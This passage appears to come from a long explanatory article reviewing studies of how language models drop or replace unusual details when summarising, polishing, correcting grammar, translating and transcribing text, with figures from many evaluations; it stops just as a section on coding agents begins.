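The score depends more on grammar than its name suggests. For the four older models, the researchers published separate counts for each kind of change. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so counting tense changes alone would have produced the same rates.

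Some of these changes are mild. For example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" when summarizing an abstract that linked bariatric surgery to a lower incidence of certain cancers, but it kept the limit to adults with obesity. The measure counts this change the same as the one in the dulaglutide summary. Yet a summary that omits a dose or duration can still count as restricted if it stays in the past tense, so checking whether a summary kept details like the 26 weeks requires a different measure.

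Still, most of the models tended to broaden conclusions rather than narrow them. The raw counts exaggerate this tendency, because four times as many of the medical abstracts could be broadened as narrowed, but it remains after correcting for that. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 80 restricted abstracts (60%) and narrowed 3 of 20 generalised ones (15%). Claude 2 showed almost no tendency either way. Across all 200 abstracts, it broadened 10 of 92 restricted ones (11%) and narrowed 13 of 108 generalised ones (12%). Its net score is close to zero even though it changed the scope of 23 conclusions, so a good net score does not mean that each summary is faithful.

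Whether broad claims are also the typical ones depends on the kind of text. Most of the medical abstracts drew restricted conclusions, so sweeping ones were unusual there, though they may be common in writing for the general public. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have picked up the habit from scientists, who often overgeneralise in their own papers. But they did not measure the probability a model assigned to either wording, or test whether it dropped unusual limits on a claim more readily than common ones. Their results are strong evidence that models broaden claims, but only suggestive evidence that they do so because broad claims are more typical.

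### Missing facts in hospital summaries

AI-generated hospital summaries seem to omit facts more often than they invent them. In Kahl and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. AI judges are poor at catching omissions, and a judge also has to decide which of several hundred sentences in a patient's notes belong in the summary.

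Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, based that decision on clinicians' past behaviour. They trained their detector on 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a short narrative that a clinician wrote at discharge, before language models were in wide use. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared every sentence in each admission's notes with its narrative. It labelled 5.9% of the 2.9 million sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated. A much smaller model then learned to predict from a sentence and its context whether the clinician's narrative would reflect it.

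For a new patient, the detector ranks the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks each one against the AI-written summary and flags any that the summary does not cover as a candidate omission. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions. For each summary, two board-certified clinicians separately reviewed the method's ten highest-ranked candidates and ten from a rival method, in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which method had produced which candidate.

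| Candidates per summary (of 10) | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Both clinicians confirmed | 2.84 | 0.68 |

In 24 of the 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful. A 2026 summariser might do better.

The figure of 5.6 does not estimate how many facts a summary lacks, because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates, which caps the figure at ten. Finding everything would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. On other admissions, the top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had labelled as reflected in the clinician's narrative. The figure could also be too high. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed the reviewers, and the researchers did not mix in unimportant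 sentences to test whether the reviewers would confirm those too. However, the clinicians rejected two-thirds of the rival method's candidates, so they were not agreeing with everything they saw.

OmitEHR is a useful safety check but is poorly suited to studying rare detail. It learns what clinicians usually include, so it may rank an unusual fact low for the same reason a summariser might drop it. Its rules also exclude lost precision. For example, if the notes record a peak potassium level of 6.8 and the AI summary mentions only high potassium, OmitEHR treats that sentence as indirectly covered and never lists the missing number as a candidate omission.

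Most of the omissions that the clinicians confirmed are therefore details that a clinician's summary would normally include. They show that a model can fail to identify what matters, but they aren't evidence that it prefers typical details.

Summaries can also omit text because of where it appears. ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a study of product reviews in which about 10% of the summaries focused on the opening lines and dropped later text. If a review opens with praise and ends with the customer returning the tablet, a summary of this kind will be too favourable, even if the complaints are ordinary.

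### When the summary misses the main event

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno had models summarise two short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote ten summaries each, and 19 of the 20 did not mention the collision.

The experiment can't show that the models described a car passing through a junction because that is more predictable than a collision. Both clips contained the collision, so there was no ordinary event to compare it with, and the models may have failed to detect the impact. The collision is also the main event of the clip, not a rare detail within it.

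In a separate experiment from the same study, 331 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it a day or two later. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong road sign, a yield sign in place of a stop sign or the reverse. Asked which of the two signs they had seen, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people adopted the summary's mistake even though they had watched the clip themselves. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary did not protect them.

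### Nationalities guessed from names

The clearest evidence of a pull towards the typical comes from substitution, though the models tested are old. In 2023, Ladhak and colleagues published a test that used biographies. They replaced each person's name with one associated with another country and left the rest unchanged, including the stated nationality.

Suppose an article describes a Dutch footballer, and the player's name is replaced with Ram Gupta. The word "Dutch" is harder to predict next to that name. If the summary calls the player Indian, the model has relied on the name over what the article states. This is close to a matched-pair test, and better in one respect, because the detail that the summary should keep is the same word in both versions and only its context makes it typical or unusual.

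Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, ran the test on two models they trained to summarise news. BART-large, a model from 2019, gave a wrong nationality for 5.61% of the articles. The rate was 13.41% in the Asian group and 0.84% in the American group. Random copying errors would be unlikely to produce such a gap, and the researchers' examples are consistent with BART guessing from names. It called one footballer Indian when the name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen.

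The test counts any wrong nationality as an error, even one that the name does not suggest. A summary that omits nationality doesn't count as an error, so the error rate doesn't measure how often summaries kept the correct one. Measuring the effect of typicality precisely would also require the error rate for the same articles with their original names.

Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the errors. During training, they altered BART's internal representation of each article in the direction that would most damage the summary, and trained the model to produce the reference summary anyway. This cut wrong nationalities from 5.61% to 1.76%, but it also lowered the summaries' word overlap with human-written ones from 43.5 to 40.0 on ROUGE-1, a standard score out of 100.

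Gender may affect summaries in a similar way. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that gender bias in summaries, where it occurred, was often linked to hallucination.

It is hard to guess how much of this applies to current models. The other model Gupta and colleagues tested, Flan-T5 base, gave a wrong nationality in only 0.76% of cases before any special training, about a seventh of BART's rate on the same articles. Because two models of the same general design differed that much, neither rate is a safe estimate for a 2026 chatbot.

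## What changes when an AI is asked only to polish or correct prose?

Unlike a summary, a grammar correction should return the same text with fewer mistakes, so every lost detail is an error. How much a model changes the text depends heavily on the wording of the request. One of the best-known findings about "minimal" edits comes from a prompt that did not ask for minimal changes.

### Essays revised by students and by models

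In 2021, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then compared the results with the students' revisions. The researchers tried five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. All three models are small, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

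The models' revisions moved further in meaning than the students' revisions did. They also moved in a shared direction and ended up in a region of the embedding space that no human essay occupied. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least. Finishing and expanding the essays caused the largest shifts, as one would expect, since both require new material.

The models also changed the vocabulary a lot. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words at the same rates and rises as their word use differs more. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. Under the general instruction, the models used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The students typically changed the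 frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

One of Claude Haiku's grammar edits reversed the comparison behind a student's conclusion. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The edit changed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, leaving it without a reason. It also deleted "perhaps" and added a claim about production costs. The expert's comments may have prompted that addition, but they are very unlikely to have prompted the reversal.

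A general revision by GPT-5 mini kept the names Arizona and Uber from the student's opening, but reduced four objections to self-driving cars, including lost profits in other industries, to a remark that the technology is "imperfect". Counting names would not detect this loss. Measuring the embedding shift would not detect it either, because a revision that adds a new argument can shift the embedding as far as one that deletes the evidence.

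The same paper includes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 45 without AI and 55 with the option to use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Heavy users, who had the model write much of their essay, found the result less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as people without AI. The share of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the start. The model also generated much of their text instead of editing it, so the experiment has little bearing on polishing.

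### What did the prompts ask for?

The prompts in the editing study considerably weaken its most worrying claim, that models change an essay's meaning even when the user wants only minimal or grammatical edits. The "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a full rewrite, and the models treated it as one. Claude Haiku changed the vocabulary more under this prompt (0.570) than when told simply to revise the essay (0.476).

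When given the grammar prompt without the expert's comments, the models changed the text very little. On one embedding scale, the shifts were 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt. On a different scale, adding the comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled both models' shifts, from 0.012 to 0.033 and from 0.013 to 0.042.

Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the grammar prompt when a model received both. The students changed less in response to the same comments, so the contrast with human revision still holds for general editing. For grammar correction on its own, the study is better evidence that small models mostly follow instructions, though it can't rule out that they lose details.

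Other studies find that the request matters. Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the expressed certainty of scientific findings in 48.1% of its outputs when Belem and colleagues asked it to paraphrase them, and in 74.8% when they asked it to report them as if for *The New York Times*. A loosely worded request can also lead to additions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a model added new information to a peer review it was asked only to polish. The prompt had not explicitly told the model to preserve the content.

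The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* tested models with the prompt "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the tokens and kept at least 94% of every social signal, such as politeness or distress. Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the tokens and kept only 42% of the toxicity signal.

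Rewording alone does not explain that loss. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens but kept at least 89% of every signal. Llama removed features conventionally considered bad writing, deleting profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. Among milder messages, a more toxic original still produced a noticeably more toxic polished version, but among the most toxic ones, Llama almost erased the difference. This resembles a pull towards the typical, but it concerns extreme tone rather than unusual facts.

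### When an unusual word looks like a mistake

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) reports more reassuring results about content. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts from several sources, including stories, news and research papers. The embedding similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, while the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. They conclude that polishing keeps the core content but makes the style more uniform. That may well be right, but embedding similarity is too coarse to show whether the details survived, and all three models are old.

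In their example of a rewritten story, a captive struggles against leather straps on a wooden chair. GPT-3.5 dropped both "leather" and "wooden" when it made the passage more concise. The straps gave "a stained squeak" when the model corrected the syntax and grammar, but "a faint squeak" when it rephrased the passage or improved its fluency.

The published original is a paraphrase, so we can't check the author's wording. Still, "stained" very probably came from the author, because a model would be unlikely to invent it. It could be deliberate or a slip for "strained". An editor correcting prose has to decide which unlikely words are mistakes, and often can't tell from the word alone.

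### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Researchers on grammatical error correction have dealt with this problem for years, and they distinguish two standards. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines a minimal edit as one that makes only the changes needed to remove errors, and a fluency edit as one that also makes the text read like a native speaker's.

Suppose a researcher writes, "We are storing the enzyme since 2019 in trehalose for to keep it active."

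- **Minimal edit:** "We have been storing the enzyme since 2019 in trehalose to keep it active."
- **Fluency edit:** "Since 2019, we have stored the enzyme in trehalose to preserve its activity."

Both versions keep the date and the sugar. But the fluency edit also rewrites phrases that were already correct, and each extra change could lose something. Teachers have another reason to prefer minimal edits. According to *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024), annotation guidelines ask for them so that learners get help expressing what they are trying to say, rather than being told to say it differently.

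Changing more of a source than the task requires is called over-editing, and in grammar correction the usual name is over-correction. Researchers detect it by comparing a model's edits with those of human annotators:

precision = model edits that match the annotators' ÷ all model edits

recall = annotators' edits that the model also made ÷ all annotators' edits

Over-correcting lowers a model's precision, while leaving errors in place lowers its recall. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) showed the trade-off by telling GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. Its recall rose from 51.7% to 54.8%, but its precision fell from 52.8% to 48.2%.

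Newer models over-correct too. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models on 4,384 sentences from English learners' essays. The simplest prompt instructed them to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, and to copy the sentence if it had none. Only 57.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's edits matched the annotators', and 49.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

The remaining edits were not necessarily harmful. A sentence often has several valid corrections, and the 2024 study describes earlier work in which models caught real errors that the annotators had missed. An unmatched edit may also harmlessly replace a word with a synonym. Low precision therefore shows that models make many edits the annotators considered unnecessary, but not that those edits lose information.

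### What better prompts and larger batches change

*Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) showed that prompt wording could steer GPT-3 between minimal and fluency edits. Prompting can still reduce unnecessary edits in recent models, but it can also make them miss more errors. When Karpo and Chernodub told Opus 4.6 to make the smallest possible edits and not to paraphrase, its precision rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, but its recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7%. Adding eight worked examples, some of which needed no correction, raised recall to 40.6% and lowered precision to 66.1%.

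Besides the examples, the researchers tried giving the model a list of 25 types of error it was allowed to correct. Adding the list helped Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the other models. Several of the types concern word choice, and the illustration for verbs is "ambulate→walk". That correction makes sense in a learner's essay, but "ambulate" is an ordinary technical term in a hospital note. An editor that replaced the rare word with the common one there would be following its prompt. When the researchers later optimised the prompt for Google's models, the best-performing version no longer included the open-ended word-choice categories.

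Putting more sentences into each request also reduced over-correction, which the researchers had not expected. They used the same prompt throughout, with the examples and the error list. Each cell below gives the percentage for one sentence per request, followed by the percentage for 120.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Sentences left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.6 → 65.7 | 48.4 → 38.4 | 37.3 → 47.0 |
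| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.5 → 69.0 | 41.3 → 38.7 | 48.3 → 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 → 64.9 | 52.5 → 37.8 | 33.8 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 → 65.9 | 32.8 → 11.4 | 43.8 → 80.7 |

Large batches generally made the models more cautious, and Qwen3-8B corrected hardly anything. Batches of about 15 sentences gave the three large commercial models a good balance. However, Gemini 3 Flash's precision was slightly lower at 120 sentences than at one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 heavily edited a larger share of sentences. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention too thinly for stylistic rewriting, but they did not test this.

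On a separate test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision rose from about 53% with the simplest prompt to 74% with the examples, the error list and batches of 15, and to 82% with the optimised prompt. The 82% matches the precision of the best model fine-tuned for minimal edits. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) shows that voting over several runs also reduces over-correction.

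A prompt that works for one model can fail badly on another. The prompt optimised for Google's models cut Qwen3-8B's recall from 30% to 7%. Each configuration ran only once, and all the commercial models tested have newer successors. More importantly for rare detail, the scores do not distinguish a needless comma from a wrong number, and the texts tested were learners' essays, which are very different from laboratory protocols.

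### How many numbers and names survive?

Nakajima and Mizuno counted the details directly, but their rewrites were made by way of bullet points rather than by polishing, a process that should lose more detail than polishing would. Even so, the median rewrite from each of the 23 model versions kept every numeral in its original. The median share of capitalised names and terms kept ranged from 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 1 for eight versions, and the mean share ranged from 0.70 for Terra to 0.87 for Qwen2.5.

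A median of 1 for numerals is compatible with frequent losses. Of the 4,000 abstracts, 1,293 contain no numerals and automatically score 1. The median is 1 as long as half of the rewrites score 1, so only about 707 of the other 2,707 abstracts (26%) need to keep all their numerals. The remaining 74% could each lose a number without changing the median.

The means show that the losses were also large where they occurred. Llama 4 Maverick's mean was 0.748, which is 0.252 short of perfect. At least half of its rewrites lost nothing, so the rest must account for the whole shortfall:

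average loss among rewrites that lost a numeral ≥ 0.252 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.50

When Maverick lost any numerals, it lost at least half of them on average. Muse-Glimmer, the version with the highest mean, lost at least 19% on average when it lost any. Abstracts with numerals typically contain only two different ones, so losing half often means losing a single number. If it is a dose or a sample size, the rewrite may be useless to a reader who needs that number, even if the median rewrite did well.

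Names and terms have less of this problem, because 86% of the abstracts contain at least one and the typical number is five. Leaving out the abstracts that have none lowers the means only a little, to about 0.66 for Terra and 0.85 for Qwen2.5. But some of the apparent losses are artefacts of the counting rule, which ignores names at the start of a sentence. If a rewrite moves "Drosophila" there and doesn't mention it elsewhere, the name counts as lost.

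The two readers of the 80 sampled rewrites independently noted that details were repeatedly missing, which suggests that at least some of the losses are real. Parentheses, which often hold sample sizes, statistics and examples in abstracts, also became less frequent in 16 of the 40 rewrites by GPT-5 and 25 of the 40 by Llama 4 Maverick.

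## Do translation and transcription systems replace unusual words with common ones?

A translation or transcription model that is unsure of a word may choose the more common candidate. A translator has to replace nearly every word of the source, so a detail survives if the new word means the same thing, whereas any change in a transcription is an error, even one that fixes a spelling mistake.

### Frequent words gain and rare words vanish

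The evidence from translation predates chatbots. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) trained three kinds of system on European Parliament proceedings. One was an older phrase-based design, and the other two were neural networks, including a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each system translated the English side of its own training data, and the researchers compared word frequencies in the output with those in the human text. The systems had already seen these sentences, so unfamiliar material couldn't explain any losses.

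For French, the researchers classed about 6,700 words as frequent and the other 124,000 as infrequent. The Transformer's output lacked only 3 of the frequent words but 70% of the infrequent ones. The phrase-based system's output lacked none of the frequent words and 36% of the infrequent ones. In Spanish, the systems translated "picture" as "imagen" even more often than people did, and its rarest translations disappeared.

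These systems worked with whole words, which may have put the neural ones at a disadvantage. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, repeated the comparison with neural systems that could build rare words out of fragments, and still found losses, though smaller ones. Words outside the 2,000 most frequent made up 13.6% of the human French text and 10.9 to 11.8% of the machine translations. All three systems also used the most common translation of each English word slightly more often than people did.

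Another of their measures concerns grammatical forms. The table shows how often each form of the French word for "president" occurred.

| Form | Human text | Phrase-based | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| président (masculine) | 93,774 | 99,367 | 95,272 | 92,946 |
| présidents (masculine plural) | 2,029 | 2,019 | 2,039 | 1,952 |
| présidente (feminine) | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |
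| présidentes (feminine plural) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers summarised such counts with Shannon entropy, which here is the average surprisal of a form once the word itself is known:

entropy = −Σ p(form) × log₂ p(form)

If a system always used the same form, the entropy would be zero. Converted to bits, it was 0.26 for the human text and 0.18 to 0.20 for the three systems.

The disappearance of the plural "présidentes" is the most quoted result, but it is based on eight uses. The singular "présidente" is much better evidence, because even the Transformer, which kept the most uses of it, lost more than half. The plural vanished in a single pass in the 2021 experiment, although *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) presents its loss as a result of iterative training, in which models learn from machine-written text.

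Not all of these changes lose detail. If the source text has "the president" and no other clue to gender, a system that chooses the masculine "président" has added an assumption rather than dropped a fact. The same choice would be an error for "Madam President", where the gender is given. Technical translators also try to use one term consistently, which deliberately lowers diversity. The counts show a shift towards frequent forms, but not how often it made a translation wrong.

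Vanmassenhove argues in a position paper that language models have the same bias, but the paper contains no new measurements. Better evidence on recent models comes from experts who checked the models' translations against the source.

### Rare drug ingredients in Galen's Greek

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations. The other ten came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists reviewed each translation without knowing which model had produced it, and agreed on a list of errors. The score starts at 100 and falls with the number and severity of errors per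 word:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ words

The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the recipe book. Most of that gap came from two recipe passages on which every model failed. On one, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, while Claude scored 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. Without those two passages, the recipe book averaged 91.4, so the lack of an earlier translation to memorise can't explain much of the gap.

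To measure rarity, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked it up in a collection of 10 million words of ancient Greek, mostly literary. They counted a word as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times. Rare words made up 41% and 43% of the vocabulary in the two failed passages, and no more than 24% in any other passage.

Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words had an almost perfect negative correlation with the score (r = −0.97). That figure depends heavily on the two failed passages, and across the other eight the correlation is −0.71 (p = 0.051). No passage had a share between 24% and 41%, so the study can't show whether quality declines steadily or drops sharply at some point. It does support using the share of rare words as a warning sign, which is useful because the words are easy to count and no translation is needed. COMET, a standard automatic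 score, would have been a poor substitute, because it gave GPT-5's zero-scoring translation 73.3, barely below the model's average of 75.1 for the recipe book.

Of the 57 critical errors in the recipe translations, 20 concerned minerals and 15 plants. Some of those terms puzzle experts too, but many have a clear English equivalent, such as "elelisphakos", which means sage. The models mistranslated such words, got them partly right, or spelled out the Greek in Latin letters.

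The study is good evidence that rare terms lead to errors, but weaker evidence that the errors tend towards common words, because spelling out the Greek is the opposite of replacing a rare word with a common one. All three models have newer successors, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on those.

### Not knowing a term, or preferring another

A model can get a rare term wrong because it hasn't learned what the term means, so the source does little to raise the probability of the right translation. Or it may have learned the right translation but give a higher probability to a more common one. A glossary would supply the missing translation in the first case, but in the second the model might also need an instruction to use the glossary.

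Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, used a scoring method that helps separate the two cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 160 English terms, each in a sentence, and asked for the main French equivalent plus any secondary or rare ones. Half the terms came from the earth and environmental sciences and half from language technology. A professional translator gave full credit if the correct main equivalent was listed first, partial credit if it appeared lower down, and none if it was missing.

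For "megathrust earthquake", one answer gave "séisme de mégaséquence" and "méga-séisme de subduction", but not the correct "séisme de méga-chevauchement", which the model seems not to have known. For "cross-entropy loss", a quantity that developers minimise when training a model, the answer listed "entropie croisée" first and the correct "perte d'entropie croisée" second. The model could produce the full term, but a translation that used its first choice would have omitted "loss".

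Claude had the best single result, and GPT-4o was the weakest overall. The models' reported confidence was usually high even when they missed the correct term, so a translator can't use it to find these errors.

The ranking doesn't measure preference alone, though, because the prompt defined the main equivalent partly as the more frequent one. A model that put the wrong term first may have misjudged which term specialists usually write. The study also didn't record how common each term was. A more direct test would ask a model to define a rare term in one session and translate a passage containing it in another. If the model defines the term correctly but translates it with a more common word that has a different meaning, the error can't be due to the model not knowing the term.

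### Correcting words that were already right

The question is simpler for transcription than for translation, because the correct word is on the page. Archives use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn images of pages into text, and some then use a language model to correct the errors.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) ran five extraction methods on Spanish publications about the Visigothic kingdom, with and without a correction step by Qwen3 8B. They instructed the model to correct only errors and keep the content exactly as it was, but it changed "possessores", a correct Latin term, to "poseedores", the similar Spanish word for owners. It also failed to correct "vándulos", a recognition error for "vándalos" (Vandals).

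The correction step lowered overall accuracy for all five methods. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed correctly, averaged over documents.

| Extraction method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF (embedded text only) | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Docling (embedded text only) | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 78.1 | 67.4 |
| Docling with Tesseract | 82.3 | 73.9 |
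| Marker | 97.7 | 79.3 |

The results were slightly better on pages with several columns, where correction raised word accuracy for two of the methods.

Normalised Latin can't account for most of the damage. On clean scans, correction cut Marker's word accuracy from 98.0% to 45.4%, and these documents can't have been half Latin. Qwen sometimes wrote explanations instead of returning the text, and every added word counts as an error. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B's raw output for eighteenth-century English scored 53.6% worse than the uncorrected text, but 38.7% better than it once a program had trimmed the commentary around the corrections.

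"Possessores" is therefore a clear example of a common word replacing a rare one, but the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often that happened.

### Names and spellings in a dictatorship's files

Newer systems skip the separate correction step. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, transcribes the page directly. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. It tested only models that could be run locally, because the archive is sensitive.

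The new models did very well on the usual measure, character error rate. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for DocTR, the best traditional system. But the new models often corrected the original spelling, even though the prompt told them to preserve it, and they did so inconsistently. Qwen changed the misspelled "avejas" but kept "permamentes", which should have been "permanentes". DocTR made no such corrections, though it misread letters.

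Some of the substitutions were far more serious. Models replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, usually where the page was clearly legible. They also added names to lists of people. Where a region contained no readable text, most models wrote plausible words instead of the illegible-text marker specified in the prompt, and the words differed between models. Surya, a specialised model, tended to read ambiguous Spanish words as English ones.

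Such mistakes barely change the character error rate. Replacing a six-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.3 percentage points, even if the transcript now names the wrong person as the accused. These are examples rather than counts, so they don't show which models make such mistakes most often. Gardella and colleagues suspect that the models rely on learned expectations about names. That would fit a tendency to replace unusual names with common ones, but they did not check whether the new names were more common.

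### When correction works

Language models can correct OCR errors very well. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026), four teams corrected English, French and German texts from the seventeenth to twentieth centuries without seeing the page images. The error rate was the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the sum of those characters and the correct ones.

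The best system, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, cut the error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%. Its consistency score, the share of texts it improved minus the share it made worse, was 0.90, so at least 90% of the texts improved and at most 5% got worse. The British Library's entry used only prompts, with DeepSeek for English and Gemma 3 for French and German, and reached an error rate of 1.06%.

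The winning team trained a Mistral model further on documents from before 1900, then on pairs of faulty and corrected texts. It also used a judge to flag suspicious corrections and retry them, which cut the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. A model trained on many old documents should assign higher probabilities to old words, so the extra training may well have protected them. But the competition did not test each part of the system separately, so the judge could account for much of the system's success.

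One team used Qwen3 8B, the model that did so badly on the Spanish documents. Their prompt asked it to preserve historical spelling, and they kept the original text if the output was much too short or too long. In English, the corrections lowered the error rate from 2.15% to 1.76%. In French, the model improved far more texts than it damaged, but the damage was severe enough to raise the overall rate slightly, from 1.76% to 1.85%. The texts and scoring differ from those in the Spanish study, but the English result suggests that the safeguards around a model matter a good deal.

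Over-correction was the biggest problem in texts that were already accurate. In the cleanest set, only 0.40% of characters were wrong, and the best system reduced that to 0.29%. With so few errors to fix, a model that makes many changes will mostly change correct text.

### Rare words in speech

Speech recognition faces the same problem in a purer form, because the source is sound and similar words can be hard to tell apart. A recogniser has to weigh how well each word fits the sound against how probable the word is in that sentence:

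P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

Suppose a doctor dictates the name of a rarely prescribed drug that sounds like a common one. The recording fits the rare name 20 times better, but the common name is 100 times as probable in that sentence (both numbers are invented), so the transcription system picks the common name, which is 5 times as likely overall.

If those probabilities are accurate, the common name is the best guess. A recogniser that always makes the best guess will make the fewest mistakes overall, but it could get the rare drug wrong every time a doctor says it that unclearly. Frequency bias in transcription can therefore arise even in a well-trained model, because it minimises average errors when the evidence is unclear. That would not justify the Uruguayan substitutions, since most of those words were legible.

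Word error rate, the standard measure, hides this problem just as character error rate does, so researchers need to report errors on rare words separately. They could also run a matched-pair test in which the same speaker records each sentence twice, once with a common name and once with a rare one. The two names should be equally easy to hear, or the test would partly measure pronunciation.

The document studies support this argument only by analogy. They did not test speech, so they can't show how often current recognisers replace rare words with common ones.

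### When users want modern spelling

Some users prefer normalised spelling to an exact copy, because searching old newspapers for a modern word misses articles that spell it differently. The competition's rules reflected this preference. Its scoring ignored capital letters and punctuation, and its reference texts did not preserve old letter shapes such as the long s (ſ). Its results therefore measure how searchable the corrected texts are more than how exactly they match the page. A replaced word such as "poseedores" would still have counted as an error.

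How the scoring treats old letter forms can even decide whether a correction counts as a success. Kanerva and colleagues had GPT-4o correct Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918, which often used "w" where modern Finnish has "v". GPT-4o's corrections reduced character errors by 11.9% when the scoring treated the two letters as the same, but the same corrections increased errors by 10.1% when it didn't. For English, the improvement was 58.1% with old letter forms normalised and 34.9% without. GPT-4o is an old model, but the scoring problem would affect any newer one.

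A historian of spelling, or a court that relies on a document as evidence, needs the text as it stands. An archive can serve them, as well as people searching for modern spellings, by keeping an exact transcription and building a separate normalised copy for search. For simple changes such as "w" to "v", a fixed rule is safer than a language model because it treats every word alike and anyone can look up what it changed. When corrections are silent and inconsistent, as in the Uruguayan transcriptions, a search for the modern spelling still misses some pages, and a reader who finds a correctly spelled word can't tell whether the original writer spelled it that way.

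## Do coding agents rewrite unusual code into standard code?

Code has a safeguard that essays and protocols lack, because a developer can run tests on the edited version. But tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check. Suppose this Python function sends a payment and tries again if it fails:

```python
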